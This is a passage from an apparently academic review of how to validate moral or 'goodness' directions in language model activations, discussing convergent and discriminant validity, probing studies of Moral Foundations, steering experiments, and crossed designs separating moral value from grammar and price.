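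Li and colleagues tested a gratitude score on texts that people had labeled for gratitude. Topic features accounted for 78% of the variance in the score, but adding the score to the nuisance attributes still improved the prediction of the labels, from 0.966 to 0.983 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The large overlap is less of a problem than it seems, because a word like "thanks" is both a topic word and the main sign of gratitude. Words for pain and rescue will probably also be both topic words and evidence about goodness.

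The second regression is a fair test of the valence reading when *Z* is pleasantness, but it doesn't work when *Z* is popular approval. The labels come from people's judgments, so approval would predict them almost perfectly and the score would add nothing to the prediction, even if the score measured goodness better than the labels did.

### Texts, prompts or models as cases

Psychologists usually correlate test scores across people. If 200 students take two anxiety tests, each student is one case. A direction gives a score to a text, so the natural cases are texts, and the correlation describes one direction in one model. Texts are easy to collect, and a researcher can measure every property of each text that the predicted relations involve.

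But related texts don't count as separate cases. The 68 sentences in each of Cho and colleagues' sets describe only 17 acts, so each set provides closer to 17 cases than 68 for any question about the acts' moral value.

A researcher could also treat each model as a case and test, for example, whether models in which lying ranks lower on the goodness direction also lie less. Raw scores can't be compared across models, because each model has its own activation space and scale. The researcher would first have to compute a comparable measure for each model, such as the rank of lying among 50 acts.

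The greater problem is that there are few models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a new questionnaire about their own behavior and a standard human test of the "Big Five" personality traits, which include extraversion and agreeableness. The new questionnaire also had five scales, so comparing the two gave a matrix of 25 correlations. The largest was 0.53, and none was significant after correction for testing 25 at once, which requires a correlation of about 0.59 with this many models. Contreras concludes that the matrix has "almost no resolving power" for single correlations, and estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. That estimate assumes the models are independent, but these 25 came from 17 developers, and some were different sizes of the same model.

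Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, avoided the shortage of cases by treating each prompt as a case. They gave each of 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. Each model answered under 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 short self-descriptions ("I'm allergic to peanuts") with different instructions and answer formats. This let them compute a full multitrait-multimethod matrix for each model.

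| Model | Average correlation, same trait | Average lead over correlations between different traits |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B (instruction-tuned) | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Serapio-García and colleagues required a lead of at least 0.40. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell short of this despite a high correlation for the same trait, so a study should report both the correlation and the lead. In the base version of PaLM, which was not trained to follow instructions, a trait on the first questionnaire correlated more strongly with other traits on the second than with the same trait. These matrices are a weak test of convergence, though, because both methods are questionnaires and many of their items are alike.

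How well two measures agree can depend heavily on what they are compared across. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports a comparison of two text-analysis tools that score psychological traits in online posts. Across posts, the two tools' scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average, but within a single post, their profiles of scores across all the traits agreed at 0.71. The paper attributes the low figure to differences in calibration. That can't be the whole explanation, because shifting or stretching a scale leaves a correlation unchanged. More likely, both tools give some traits high scores in nearly every post, so their profiles look alike even though they disagree about which posts show more of a trait. A goodness direction has to rank acts, so the correlation across acts is the one that matters.

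Some cases may also score high on everything. *EviDial* (2026) reports judgments, under five protocols, of whether each of nine symptoms of depression could be assessed in each participant. Judgments of the same symptom under different protocols correlated at 0.74, and judgments of different symptoms under the same protocol correlated at 0.31. After the researchers subtracted each participant's average, the correlations were 0.62 and −0.07. So the correlation between different symptoms came mostly from differences between participants that affected all the symptoms alike. Vivid descriptions of acts might similarly raise every direction's score, and subtracting each text's average would expose that. But the subtraction itself lowers correlations between different traits, so researchers should report the correlations with and without it.

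### A worked matrix for goodness

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has a model process descriptions of 300 acts and measures each act's goodness, its pleasantness for the people involved, and the public approval it could expect. The researcher measures each property in two ways, by projecting the activation onto a direction for that property (P) and by asking the model to rate the act from −10 to 10 (R). Cho and colleagues used the same two methods for moral, grammatical and economic value.

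Reliabilities are in parentheses, and correlations between the two measures of the same property are in bold. In the first version, the direction passes.

| | Good, P | Pleasant, P | Approved, P | Good, R | Pleasant, R | Approved, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, P | (0.85) | | | | | |
| Pleasant, P | 0.45 | (0.84) | | | | |
| Approved, P | 0.63 | 0.41 | (0.82) | | | |
| Good, R | **0.72** | 0.35 | 0.53 | (0.90) | | |
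| Pleasant, R | 0.36 | **0.74** | 0.33 | 0.44 | (0.91) | |
| Approved, R | 0.54 | 0.32 | **0.70** | 0.64 | 0.42 | (0.88) |

The two goodness scores correlate at 0.72. This is higher than either score's correlation with any measure of pleasantness or approval, even one that uses the same method, where the highest is 0.64. Pleasantness and approval pass the same test. Within each method and across methods, the correlation is highest between goodness and approval, lower between goodness and pleasantness, and lowest between pleasantness and approval. The matrix therefore meets all four of Campbell and Fiske's requirements. The sizes of the correlations also match the predictions, at 0.35 to 0.45 for goodness with pleasantness and 0.53 to 0.64 for goodness with approval.

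In the second version, the reliabilities are the same but the direction fails.

| | Good, P | Pleasant, P | Approved, P | Good, R | Pleasant, R | Approved, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, P | (0.85) | | | | | |
| Pleasant, P | 0.58 | (0.84) | | | | |
| Approved, P | 0.69 | 0.55 | (0.82) | | | |
| Good, R | **0.45** | 0.22 | 0.33 | (0.90) | | |
| Pleasant, R | 0.23 | **0.47** | 0.21 | 0.57 | (0.91) | |
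| Approved, R | 0.34 | 0.20 | **0.44** | 0.70 | 0.56 | (0.88) |

The two goodness scores still correlate at 0.45, but the goodness projection correlates more strongly with the projections for pleasantness (0.58) and approval (0.69). A researcher who looked only at the 0.45 could report it as evidence of convergence. Correcting it for unreliability raises it only to 0.51. Using the same method adds about 0.35 to the correlation between different properties here, compared with about 0.1 in the passing matrix.

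Method variance like this could arise if the positive sentences behind all three directions had more polished wording than the negative ones, since all three projections would then be higher for more polished sentences. It could also arise if a general impression of the act influenced all of the model's ratings, as happened with the ratings of Thorndike's teachers.

A researcher who had only the projections would not notice the problem, because their correlations of 0.58 with pleasantness and 0.69 with approval fall within the predicted ranges. When goodness is measured by one method and the related property by another, the correlations drop to 0.22 or 0.23 for pleasantness and 0.33 or 0.34 for approval, all below the predicted ranges. Predictions about related properties therefore need testing across methods as well.

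A direction can also fail without any method variance. Suppose that goodness and approval correlated at 0.71 across methods in the passing matrix. The measures of each would still converge well, but they would not distinguish goodness from approval, so the researcher would have measured only one property.

Passing would be stronger evidence if the methods were less alike, but the model's rating comes from the same network as the activation and may even depend on the direction being tested. Contreras found a possible example of similar methods inflating agreement. On a scale for how responsive models are to users, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with other language models' ratings of their behavior, but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same behavior. The difference was barely significant in a single uncorrected test, so it is suggestive at best.

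A direction can also fail to match a model's ratings because the ratings are flawed. In the same study, the models answered some questions by agreeing or disagreeing with statements and others by choosing what to do in a scenario. The two formats were meant to measure the same tendencies, but the scores correlated at −0.07 on average. If a promising direction matches the model's ratings poorly, a researcher should try several ways of asking for the ratings before abandoning the direction.

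### Standards for belief and their counterparts

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four comparable standards that a language model's internal representation should meet before anyone treats it as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the beliefs that a probe reads off should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. If a model has beliefs at all, true ones should help explain why it performs well.
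- Coherence: the beliefs should be consistent, survive rephrasing, and extend to combinations of sentences. A probe that works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author" should also work when "and" joins them.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the representation should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Otherwise it would be of little use on a subject where nobody has checked it.
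- Use: the model should rely on the representation in producing its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no single standard is enough. Probes that other researchers had trained for accuracy scored over 80% on common facts, but between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", which the original data lacked. Coherence is easier to test because the tester doesn't need to know the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent believer gives the two possibilities probabilities that add up to 1. However, what most Westerners believe is nearly as coherent as what is true, so a coherent representation could track either.

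Three of the standards carry over to goodness fairly well. To meet the use standard, changing the activations along the direction should change the model's moral judgments and choices. To meet uniformity, the same direction should work for promises, violence, fairness and the treatment of animals. To meet coherence, the direction should satisfy formal constraints, such as giving similar cases similar verdicts and never ranking A above B, B above C and C above A.

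Accuracy has no clear counterpart for goodness. In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) met the same difficulty when applying the four standards to emotions in language models. Zare holds that an emotion is not correct about the world in the way a belief is. The nearest equivalent is whether the emotion is appropriate to its situation, which is a normative question. Goodness differs somewhat, since many philosophers think moral judgments can be true, but beyond the easy cases they don't agree on which ones are.

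Belief probes have a milder version of this problem. Herrmann and Levinstein would leave disputed claims such as "humans have free will" out of an accuracy test, even though people would like to know what models believe about them. They hope that a representation that is accurate on settled questions and uniform across topics will also reveal what the model believes about unsettled ones. A researcher could likewise check a goodness direction on easy cases and then apply it to hard ones, but a direction for prevailing moral opinion would be just as accurate on the easy cases and could be just as uniform.

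### Choosing the predictions

The predictions in the table depend on moral assumptions, because some moral theories regard readings listed as rivals in the table as correct. A hedonistic utilitarian, who thinks that only pleasure and pain ultimately matter, would expect goodness to correlate almost perfectly with pleasantness, provided that everyone's pleasure was counted. An egoist, who thinks people ought to do what benefits themselves, would expect the same of prudence. A relativist who defines a good act as one that the agent's society approves of would consider a score faulty if it departed from local approval.

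Even someone who rejects all three theories has to make moral judgments to fill in the table. The predicted correlation with harm depends on how many harmless wrongs there are, and people disagree about whether acts like disrespecting a corpse or breaking a taboo in private count as harmless wrongs. The prediction for reasons depends on how much people can be morally required to do. A researcher can't avoid these judgments by using average opinion, because that would build the popular approval reading into the test.

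This makes it easy to adjust the predictions after seeing the results. If a direction correlates at 0.85 with pleasantness, its developer can decide that utilitarianism is partly right and that goodness should correlate highly with pleasantness. Freiesleben points out that revising a network also revises the meaning of the construct, and the philosophical view called moral functionalism would imply the same for moral words. After enough revisions almost any direction would pass, but "goodness" would then mean whatever the direction tracked.

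Researchers can guard against this by publishing their predictions before they compute any scores. They should also fix the signs and ranges, the texts, the source of the ratings and how large a miss counts as a failure. Li and colleagues ask for the list of nuisance attributes in advance too. The request is justified by their review of 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that offered computational measures of abstract social concepts. Eleven of the papers properly reported reliability, but only one established convergent validity, and none fully established discriminant validity.

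Researchers can still change a plan they fixed in advance. Contreras preregistered a rule for deciding how many scales the questionnaire should have. The rule gave 19, most of them apparently products of the method, and Contreras chose five scales after comparing several solutions. The paper lists this as a departure from the plan, so readers can judge whether it was reasonable.

Researchers who disagree about ethics can each publish a list of the relations they expect a goodness direction to show, then test the same direction against both lists. If one researcher is a utilitarian and the direction's scores fit only the utilitarian's list, both researchers can accept that finding about the direction without giving up their moral views.

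## Correlational studies of human agreement and moral structure

The simplest evidence for a moral direction is that its scores agree with people's moral ratings. For a second kind of evidence, researchers extract several moral directions from one model and test whether they relate to one another as moral psychology predicts.

### A moral direction in BERT

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) found an early moral direction in BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts missing words in a sentence. They put each of 54 verbs, ranging from "murder" through "dream" to "welcome", into ten questions such as "Should I …?" and "Is it okay to …?". They used BERT to turn each question into an embedding, a single vector for the whole sentence, and averaged the ten embeddings for each verb. They then applied principal component analysis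 (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They called this first component the moral direction, and it accounted for about 26% of the variance.

To test the direction, researchers asked 29 volunteers in Darmstadt and 234 online workers in ten countries 117 yes-or-no questions, such as "Should I steal money?" The direction's scores correlated with the answers at 0.78 in the first group and 0.79 in the second. In the examples below, all scores run from −1 to 1.

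| Action | BERT's direction | Darmstadt volunteers | Online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Greeting my friend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

An act's score on the direction depends on more than the verb, since killing time and killing people score differently. But the high correlation comes largely from the wide gap between acts nearly everyone approves of and acts nearly everyone condemns, so a direction that only separated those two groups could correlate about as well. Among the acts that Schramowski and colleagues list individually, the online workers gave seven a score of 0.9, and BERT's scores for those seven range from 0.1 to 0.8.

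It is also doubtful that the direction tracks morality in particular. Greeting a friend scores far above helping old people, and the verbs at the top of the scale ("congratulate", "compliment", "welcome", "smile") describe friendliness more than virtue. The ten questions include "Is it polite to …?" and "Is it recommended to …?", which concern manners and prudence. The raters' question was also broad, and all the Darmstadt volunteers thought they should have savings, presumably because saving is wise. So the agreement fits a direction for norms of any kind, or for pleasantness, about as well as one for moral goodness.

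PCA doesn't use labels, but the choice of verbs supplied some of the information that labels would have. Schramowski and colleagues took their verbs from the positive and negative ends of an earlier moral scoring method and added neutral ones. When they repeated the procedure with randomly chosen verbs, the first component explained about 15% of the variance and correlated moderately or not at all with the human answers.

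In a further test, the direction gave the better of two similar statements the higher score 84% of the time, for example scoring a shot at a paper target above a shot at a person. Schramowski and colleagues also used it to block low-scoring continuations while another model, GPT-2, wrote text, which reduced the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation from 71% to 31%. This reduction doesn't distinguish a goodness direction from a valence direction, since both should give insults low scores. Schramowski and colleagues made no claim about goodness itself, and warned that such models "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong".

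### Human wellbeing in embeddings

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applied PCA to the output of a newer OpenAI embedding model. It used the utilitarian part of ETHICS, a large set of moral test questions, in which crowdworkers had ranked everyday scenarios by how pleasant they would be. An earlier version of the study, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023), gives the example of buying a new toothbrush whose bristles either feel soft or hurt the gums.

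The first principal component picked the more pleasant scenario in 73.9% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The labels were used only to decide which end of the component was pleasant and where to put the cut-off. BERT-large, trained on the task with all the labels, gets 74.6%, but it is an older and weaker model, so the comparison somewhat favors the component. With 300 components instead of one, accuracy rose to about 82%, which means that much of the embeddings' information about pleasantness lies outside the first component.

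A reader objected that the dataset has little to do with human values, and that predicting its answers is about as relevant to those values as predicting what people watch on Netflix. Another saw no reason to expect that a model would fail to represent such a simple kind of hedonism. One of the researchers replied that they were treating this as an empirical question, and that it was still unclear whether a model's knowledge of wellbeing is robust enough to serve as a goal for an AI system. The paper acknowledges that the dataset offers a narrow, crowdsourced view of ethics.

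The objection is right about goodness, since buying a softer toothbrush is not a morally better act. The result is still useful for construct validation. To show that a goodness direction differs from valence, a researcher needs a valence direction to compare it with, and Freire and colleagues' component is a candidate.

### Moral Foundations Theory and its predicted split

More recent studies look for several moral directions instead of one. Most take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed. It holds that its six categories, or foundations, are innate concerns, with liberty a later addition to the list. A rival theory traces all moral judgment to perceived harm, and a third, morality as cooperation, lists seven domains.

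The theory also divides the foundations into two kinds. Care, fairness and liberty are *individualizing* because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity are *binding* because they hold groups together. The theory predicts that people who strongly value one binding foundation will tend to value the others. Surveys have linked the binding foundations to political conservatism. If a model's moral directions have the same structure, directions for foundations of the same kind should resemble one another more than directions for foundations of different kinds.

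A model could represent morality well without showing the split. Cross-cultural research cited by Yu and colleagues found that the foundations often form one connected network, and that no single pattern holds in every society.

### Fourteen models tested on Reddit posts

Yu and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They used the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing that psychologists wrote and tested on people. A typical one begins "You see a girl laughing at another student". They then used GPT-5 mini to generate more in the same style, so that each moral foundation had over 200. Each foundation's direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on that foundation's vignettes and on a control category, breaches of social convention.

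The control removes much of what all breaches of a norm have in common. The vignettes also differ in emotional tone, at least by the measure Yu and colleagues used. An automatic sentiment score averaged 0.21 for loyalty, −0.19 for authority and 0.01 for social conventions, on a scale from −1 to 1. But the scoring tool relies heavily on individual words, so it may count the mocking laughter in the example as positive.

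Yu and colleagues used Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation, and gave the models only the text. They projected each post onto a foundation's direction and checked whether posts about that foundation scored higher than non-moral posts. The foundation posts scored higher for all five foundations in all seven base models, with a gap between the two groups of 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations.

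These gaps are modest. In the median base model, a randomly chosen post about authority scores higher than a randomly chosen non-moral post 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For loyalty, the figure is 56%. The directions carry some information about how people classify ordinary writing, but they would often misclassify a single post.

For each foundation, Yu and colleagues also chose the layer with the largest gap, considering only layers where the gap had the expected sign. Even a meaningless direction would probably show a positive gap at the best of several dozen layers. The restriction on sign mattered because the gap was reversed at 33% of layers on average in the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, though at only 4% in the instruction-tuned version. Using half of the posts to choose the layer and the other half to measure the gap would remove the bias from choosing the best layer.

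The foundations did not follow the predicted split. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, with which the theory pairs it. Also in 12 models, sanctity was far from all the other foundations, including the other binding ones. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14, as the theory predicts, but in some models they were nearly identical. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, they were only 0.07 standard deviations apart, while sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart.

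Yu and colleagues conclude that models represent several distinct moral concerns, which supports theories with many foundations over the theory that reduces morality to harm. The isolation of care and sanctity supports at least a partial division, but loyalty and authority nearly merge, which counts against five distinct foundations.

### Steering the foundation directions

Yu and colleagues also pushed the models' activations along or against each foundation's direction at the last token of a question, by up to 20% of the size of a typical activation. They then measured how strongly the model endorsed that foundation's items in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, they found a layer where endorsement rose steadily with the push. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, they report a slope of 1.42, so the largest push moved the answers by about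 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the 11 models they checked, pushes of this size lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points.

The figure of 68 out of 70 is less impressive than it looks. A small enough change to a network's activations in any direction has a roughly linear effect on its output, and Yu and colleagues searched all the layers for one where the effect was linear and positive, so a random direction could often pass the same search. They also scored each direction on its own foundation, which means that a direction that made the model agree more with any statement would pass the tests for both care and authority.

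A second experiment partly deals with that problem. Yu and colleagues steered along the difference between care and authority and gave the models a different questionnaire, on general human values. Its scoring subtracts each respondent's average rating, which removes any general tendency to agree. Pushing toward care should raise values such as benevolence and lower values such as tradition and conformity. Across 14 models and six outcomes, the shift had the predicted sign in 64 of 84 cases (76%), though the cases aren't independent, since one outcome is the average of two others. Only four models moved as predicted on a separate question about political ideology, and those four also moved as predicted on all six outcomes. The base version of Mistral 7B moved the wrong way on all seven.

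Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation as a sum of a few learned features, to find out what the directions contain. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, features close to the care direction responded to accounts of atrocities and extreme suffering. Features close to the authority direction included one for organizational management and one for job titles such as "assistant professor". The authority direction apparently responds to hierarchy as a topic, whether or not anyone has defied it. In 17 of 20 comparisons, steering along the ten features closest to a direction changed the questionnaire answers more than steering along the direction itself. A direction can therefore shift moral answers even if much of what it tracks is not moral.

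### The angles between six topic directions

Reblitz-Richardson measured the similarity of moral directions by their cosine. The cosine is 1 when two directions are identical, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Cosines near 1 between each pair of the six foundation directions would mean that the model has a single detector for moral content, while cosines near 0 would mean that it has six unrelated detectors. In OLMo-2 1B the cosines fell in between, with a mean of 0.26 at layer 7.

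| | Care | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.264 | | | | |
| Liberty | 0.221 | 0.236 | | | |
| Loyalty | 0.250 | 0.294 | 0.317 | | |
| Authority | 0.188 | 0.292 | 0.324 | 0.329 | |
| Sanctity | 0.229 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.242 | 0.298 |

The positive cosines could have come from the method, because every probe compared charged sentences with neutral ones. To check, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral directions in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their mean cosine was 0.013 when each concept had its own matched neutral sentences, as the moral concepts did, and 0.53 when all six shared one set of neutral sentences.

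A simplified calculation explains the jump. Suppose the sentences for two concepts have mean activations *m*₁ and *m*₂, the shared neutral sentences have mean *n*, and all three vectors have length one and are at right angles. The two directions are *m*₁ − *n* and *m*₂ − *n*, and

(*m*₁ − *n*) · (*m*₂ − *n*) = *m*₁ · *m*₂ − *m*₁ · *n* − *n* · *m*₂ + *n* · *n* = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1

Each direction has length √2, so their cosine is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5, even though the concepts are unrelated. If each concept had its own neutral sentences, the last term would also be 0, and so would the cosine. Anyone comparing moral directions therefore needs to know whether the directions share a baseline.

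The matched neutral sentences rule out this explanation for the moral cosines, but not others. Moral sentences tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson says that the study did not test whether the shared part is emotional charge. One of the six non-moral concepts was sentiment, but a single emotional concept can't show how much six of them would share. Another problem is that the moral categories, such as care and loyalty, belong to one subject, while the non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, do not. Six branches of medicine or cooking might well have a mean cosine of 0.26 too. Until someone tests that, the contrast between 0.26 and 0.013 shows that the moral categories are related, but not that they are related by something specifically moral.

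The directions are imprecise. Each probe had 2,048 weights and a constant to fit from only 32 pairs of sentences (64 examples), so many different directions can separate the training sentences perfectly. Reblitz-Richardson therefore retrained each probe 200 times on random resamples of its pairs. From layer 6 onward, the new directions had an average cosine of about 0.8 with the original, an angle of roughly 35 degrees. New sentences would probably change the directions more, since the resamples reused the same pairs.

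Reblitz-Richardson also computed directions from five of the original vignettes per foundation, using the larger OLMo-2 7B. The cosine between these directions and those from the study's own sentences was only 0.19 for care, and ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty among the other foundations. These values are above the near-zero cosine expected of random directions, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as a sign that the directions are not just products of one dataset.

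The results look less favorable under Campbell and Fiske's requirements. Directions for different foundations measured with the same sentences had a mean cosine of 0.41 in the study's own set, and between 0.42 and 0.62 in the vignettes. A care direction resembled a loyalty direction from the same sentences more than it resembled another care direction from different sentences. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because five vignettes give a noisy direction and a shared neutral baseline raises the cosines within a set. Cosines between directions are also not correlations between scores. Still, strong method variance would produce this pattern, and a larger set of vignettes with matched neutral sentences could settle whether it did.

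### Testing for the predicted split

To test for the individualizing and binding groups, Reblitz-Richardson compared the average cosine within the groups with the average between them. At layer 7, the average within groups (0.265) was only slightly higher than the average between them (0.260). Reblitz-Richardson then compared the predicted grouping with every other way of dividing six foundations into two groups of three. The *p*-value was the share of groupings that fitted at least as well as the predicted one.

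There are only ten such groupings, so even if the predicted one had fitted best, the *p*-value would have been 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The actual values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 across layers, so at least three other groupings fitted as well or better at every layer. Reblitz-Richardson reports no evidence for the split but doesn't claim that it is absent. More categories would give a more powerful test. A newer version of the theory's questionnaire divides fairness into equality and proportionality. With liberty, that makes seven categories and 35 ways to divide them into groups of four and three, so the lowest possible *p*-value would be about 0.03.

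Neither study found the predicted split, but their positive findings agree more than their summaries suggest. Fairness is closer to authority than to care in the table above, as it was in 12 of the 14 models that Yu and colleagues tested. Loyalty and authority are the closest pair in both studies. Reblitz-Richardson emphasizes that a clustering method grouped care with sanctity at 10 of 16 layers, and suggests that both concern protecting something vulnerable. But at layer 7, care has a higher cosine with fairness and with loyalty than with sanctity. Care and sanctity also have the lowest average cosines with the other foundations, at 0.23 and 0.24, which matches Yu and colleagues' finding that these two differ from the rest.

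This agreement has some value as evidence, since the studies used different model families, sentences and ways of finding a direction. But they were not fully independent, because language models wrote most of the sentences in both, and all the models learned from similar text.

Reblitz-Richardson also studied dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as one where a nurse breaks the rules to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. For each kind of dilemma, a probe was trained to find a direction that distinguishes it from neutral text. On average, about 12% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane spanned by the directions for its two foundations, compared with 4% for unrelated pairs. The two foundations contributed about equally, and Reblitz-Richardson infers that the model represents the tension between them instead of a verdict. That inference is doubtful,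 because the labels marked only whether a text was a dilemma, so the probe was not trained to detect a verdict even if the model represented one.

### What agreement with people can show

Few researchers would take a proposed goodness direction seriously if its scores had no relation to people's judgments of easy cases. Agreement with those judgments rules out that failure. It also shows that the model has learned something about moral opinion and stores it in a form that a single direction can partly capture. The base models in both foundation studies had separable moral directions before any training to behave well, so this learning must come largely from ordinary text.

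Agreement would be much stronger evidence if the model and the raters had reached their judgments independently. But the raters grew up among people who say and write much the same things as the model's training text. BERT learned from English books and Wikipedia. The 234 online workers in Schramowski and colleagues' study came from ten countries, but they answered in English, and 180 of them lived in Brazil, India, the United Kingdom or the United States.

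In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues ran the items of a questionnaire about human values through several embedding models. From the wording alone, the models recovered the structure that psychologists find in people's answers, without special training on the subject. If text already contains the pattern of people's ratings, a correlation between a text-trained model and those ratings is partly a correlation of human opinion with itself.

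Suppose the score and the human rating of an act both consist of the prevailing opinion *m* plus separate random errors:

score = *m* + *e* and rating = *m* + *f*

If *m* has a variance of 1 and each error has a variance of 0.25, the correlation is 1 / 1.25 = 0.80, close to what Schramowski and colleagues found. The opinion *m* can be split into the act's actual goodness and a mistake that everyone shares. The correlation is 0.80 whether *m* is all goodness, all mistake or half of each. More raters would reduce *f* and raise the correlation, but would not show how much of *m* is goodness. The same applies to Cho and colleagues' check against human ratings.

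Adding a second language model as the third measure in Schimmack's formula would not help. The direction, the raters and the second model would all share the same mistakes, and the formula would count those mistakes as valid variance.

To reduce the dependence between human ratings and the model's training text, researchers could recruit raters whose communities wrote little of that text, or ask moral questions that arose after training ended. Agreement would then be harder to explain as copying, but the raters and the model could still repeat the same mistakes from older cases.

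Tests of moral structure are also hard to interpret. Psychologists based the division into individualizing and binding foundations largely on questionnaire answers, and they have published a great deal about it, some of which is probably in the training data. A model that reproduced the division might have learned it from how people make moral judgments or from articles about the theory.

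## Experiments that vary moral value independently of other qualities

Correlational studies don't control the qualities of the acts they use, and most good acts are also pleasant, polite and popular. An experimenter can separate moral value from another quality by writing sentences in which the two vary independently, which is called crossing them.

### Why crossing gives stronger evidence

Suppose a sample contains 100 sentences about acts, of which 45 describe good and pleasant acts, 45 bad and unpleasant, five good and unpleasant, and five bad and pleasant. Moral value and pleasantness correlate at 0.80 in this sample, so a direction that responded only to pleasantness would also correlate with moral value at 0.80, about as well as BERT's moral direction correlated with people's answers. If each of the four groups had 25 sentences instead, that direction's correlation with moral value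 would be zero.

More generally, suppose a score depends on moral value *M* and another quality *Q*, both measured on scales with the same spread:

score = *aM* + *bQ* + error

If *M* and *Q* correlate at *ρ*, the slope of the score on *M* alone is *a* + *bρ*, so some of the effect of *Q* looks like an effect of moral value. In a crossed set *ρ* is zero, so the slope is *a*. A regression on both qualities can also separate *a* from *b* in natural text, but the correlation increases the variance of the estimates by a factor of 1 / (1 − *ρ*²), which is about 2.8 when *ρ* is 0.80 and about 10 when *ρ* is 0.95.

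Crossed sentences can be odd, and they can't be used to measure how strongly two scores correlate in ordinary text. Some qualities are also hard to cross with moral value. A writer can easily describe a rescue in bad grammar, but would struggle to write many sentences about good acts that cause great suffering.

### Morality crossed with grammar and price

Cho and colleagues ran the most thorough crossed experiment on moral value, testing whether language models confuse the moral value of an act with the grammar of a sentence or the price of an object. One set of 68 sentences crosses 17 acts with grammar, and a second set of 68 crosses the same acts with the price of a background object. People's ratings of morality and grammar correlated at only 0.05, so any larger correlation in a model's ratings comes from the model.

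The models rated batches of ten randomly chosen sentences for one quality at a time, on a scale from −10 to 10, and the experimenters repeated this 100 times. In Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, ratings of morality and grammar correlated at 0.46. The model gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" −3.77 for grammar. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about using "my retirement saving" to fund clean water projects, although that sentence has a grammatical error and the first has none. People rated the first sentence's grammar at 8.22 and the second's at 4.95.

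Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings partly followed moral value, but its moral ratings hardly followed grammar. Its moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and at 0.06 with their grammar ratings. Its grammar ratings correlated at 0.72 with people's grammar ratings, but also at 0.45 with their moral ratings. The model's ratings of how much an object was worth also followed moral value, correlating at 0.73 with its moral ratings of the sentences and at only 0.30 with the logarithm of the real price. Objects in sentences about wrongdoing tended to get lower values than objects in sentences about good acts.

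Cho and colleagues tested several simpler explanations. One was that the model gives lower ratings to anything unusual, since wicked sentences and ungrammatical sentences might both be rare in training text. When they held constant the probability Qwen2.5 7B assigned to each sentence, the correlation between its moral and grammar ratings was still 0.49. Another was that grammatical errors obscured what the acts were. When models corrected the ungrammatical sentences, the corrections nearly always kept the actors and actions, and any loss of meaning was no greater for immoral acts than for moral ones.

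### Models that kept the qualities apart

Many models' ratings did not show the effect. In the table below, a model that separated the qualities as people do would have values near 0.05 in the two morality columns.

| Model | Grammar ratings and people's grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and people's moral ratings | Price ratings and real price (log) | Price ratings and the model's moral ratings |
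|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

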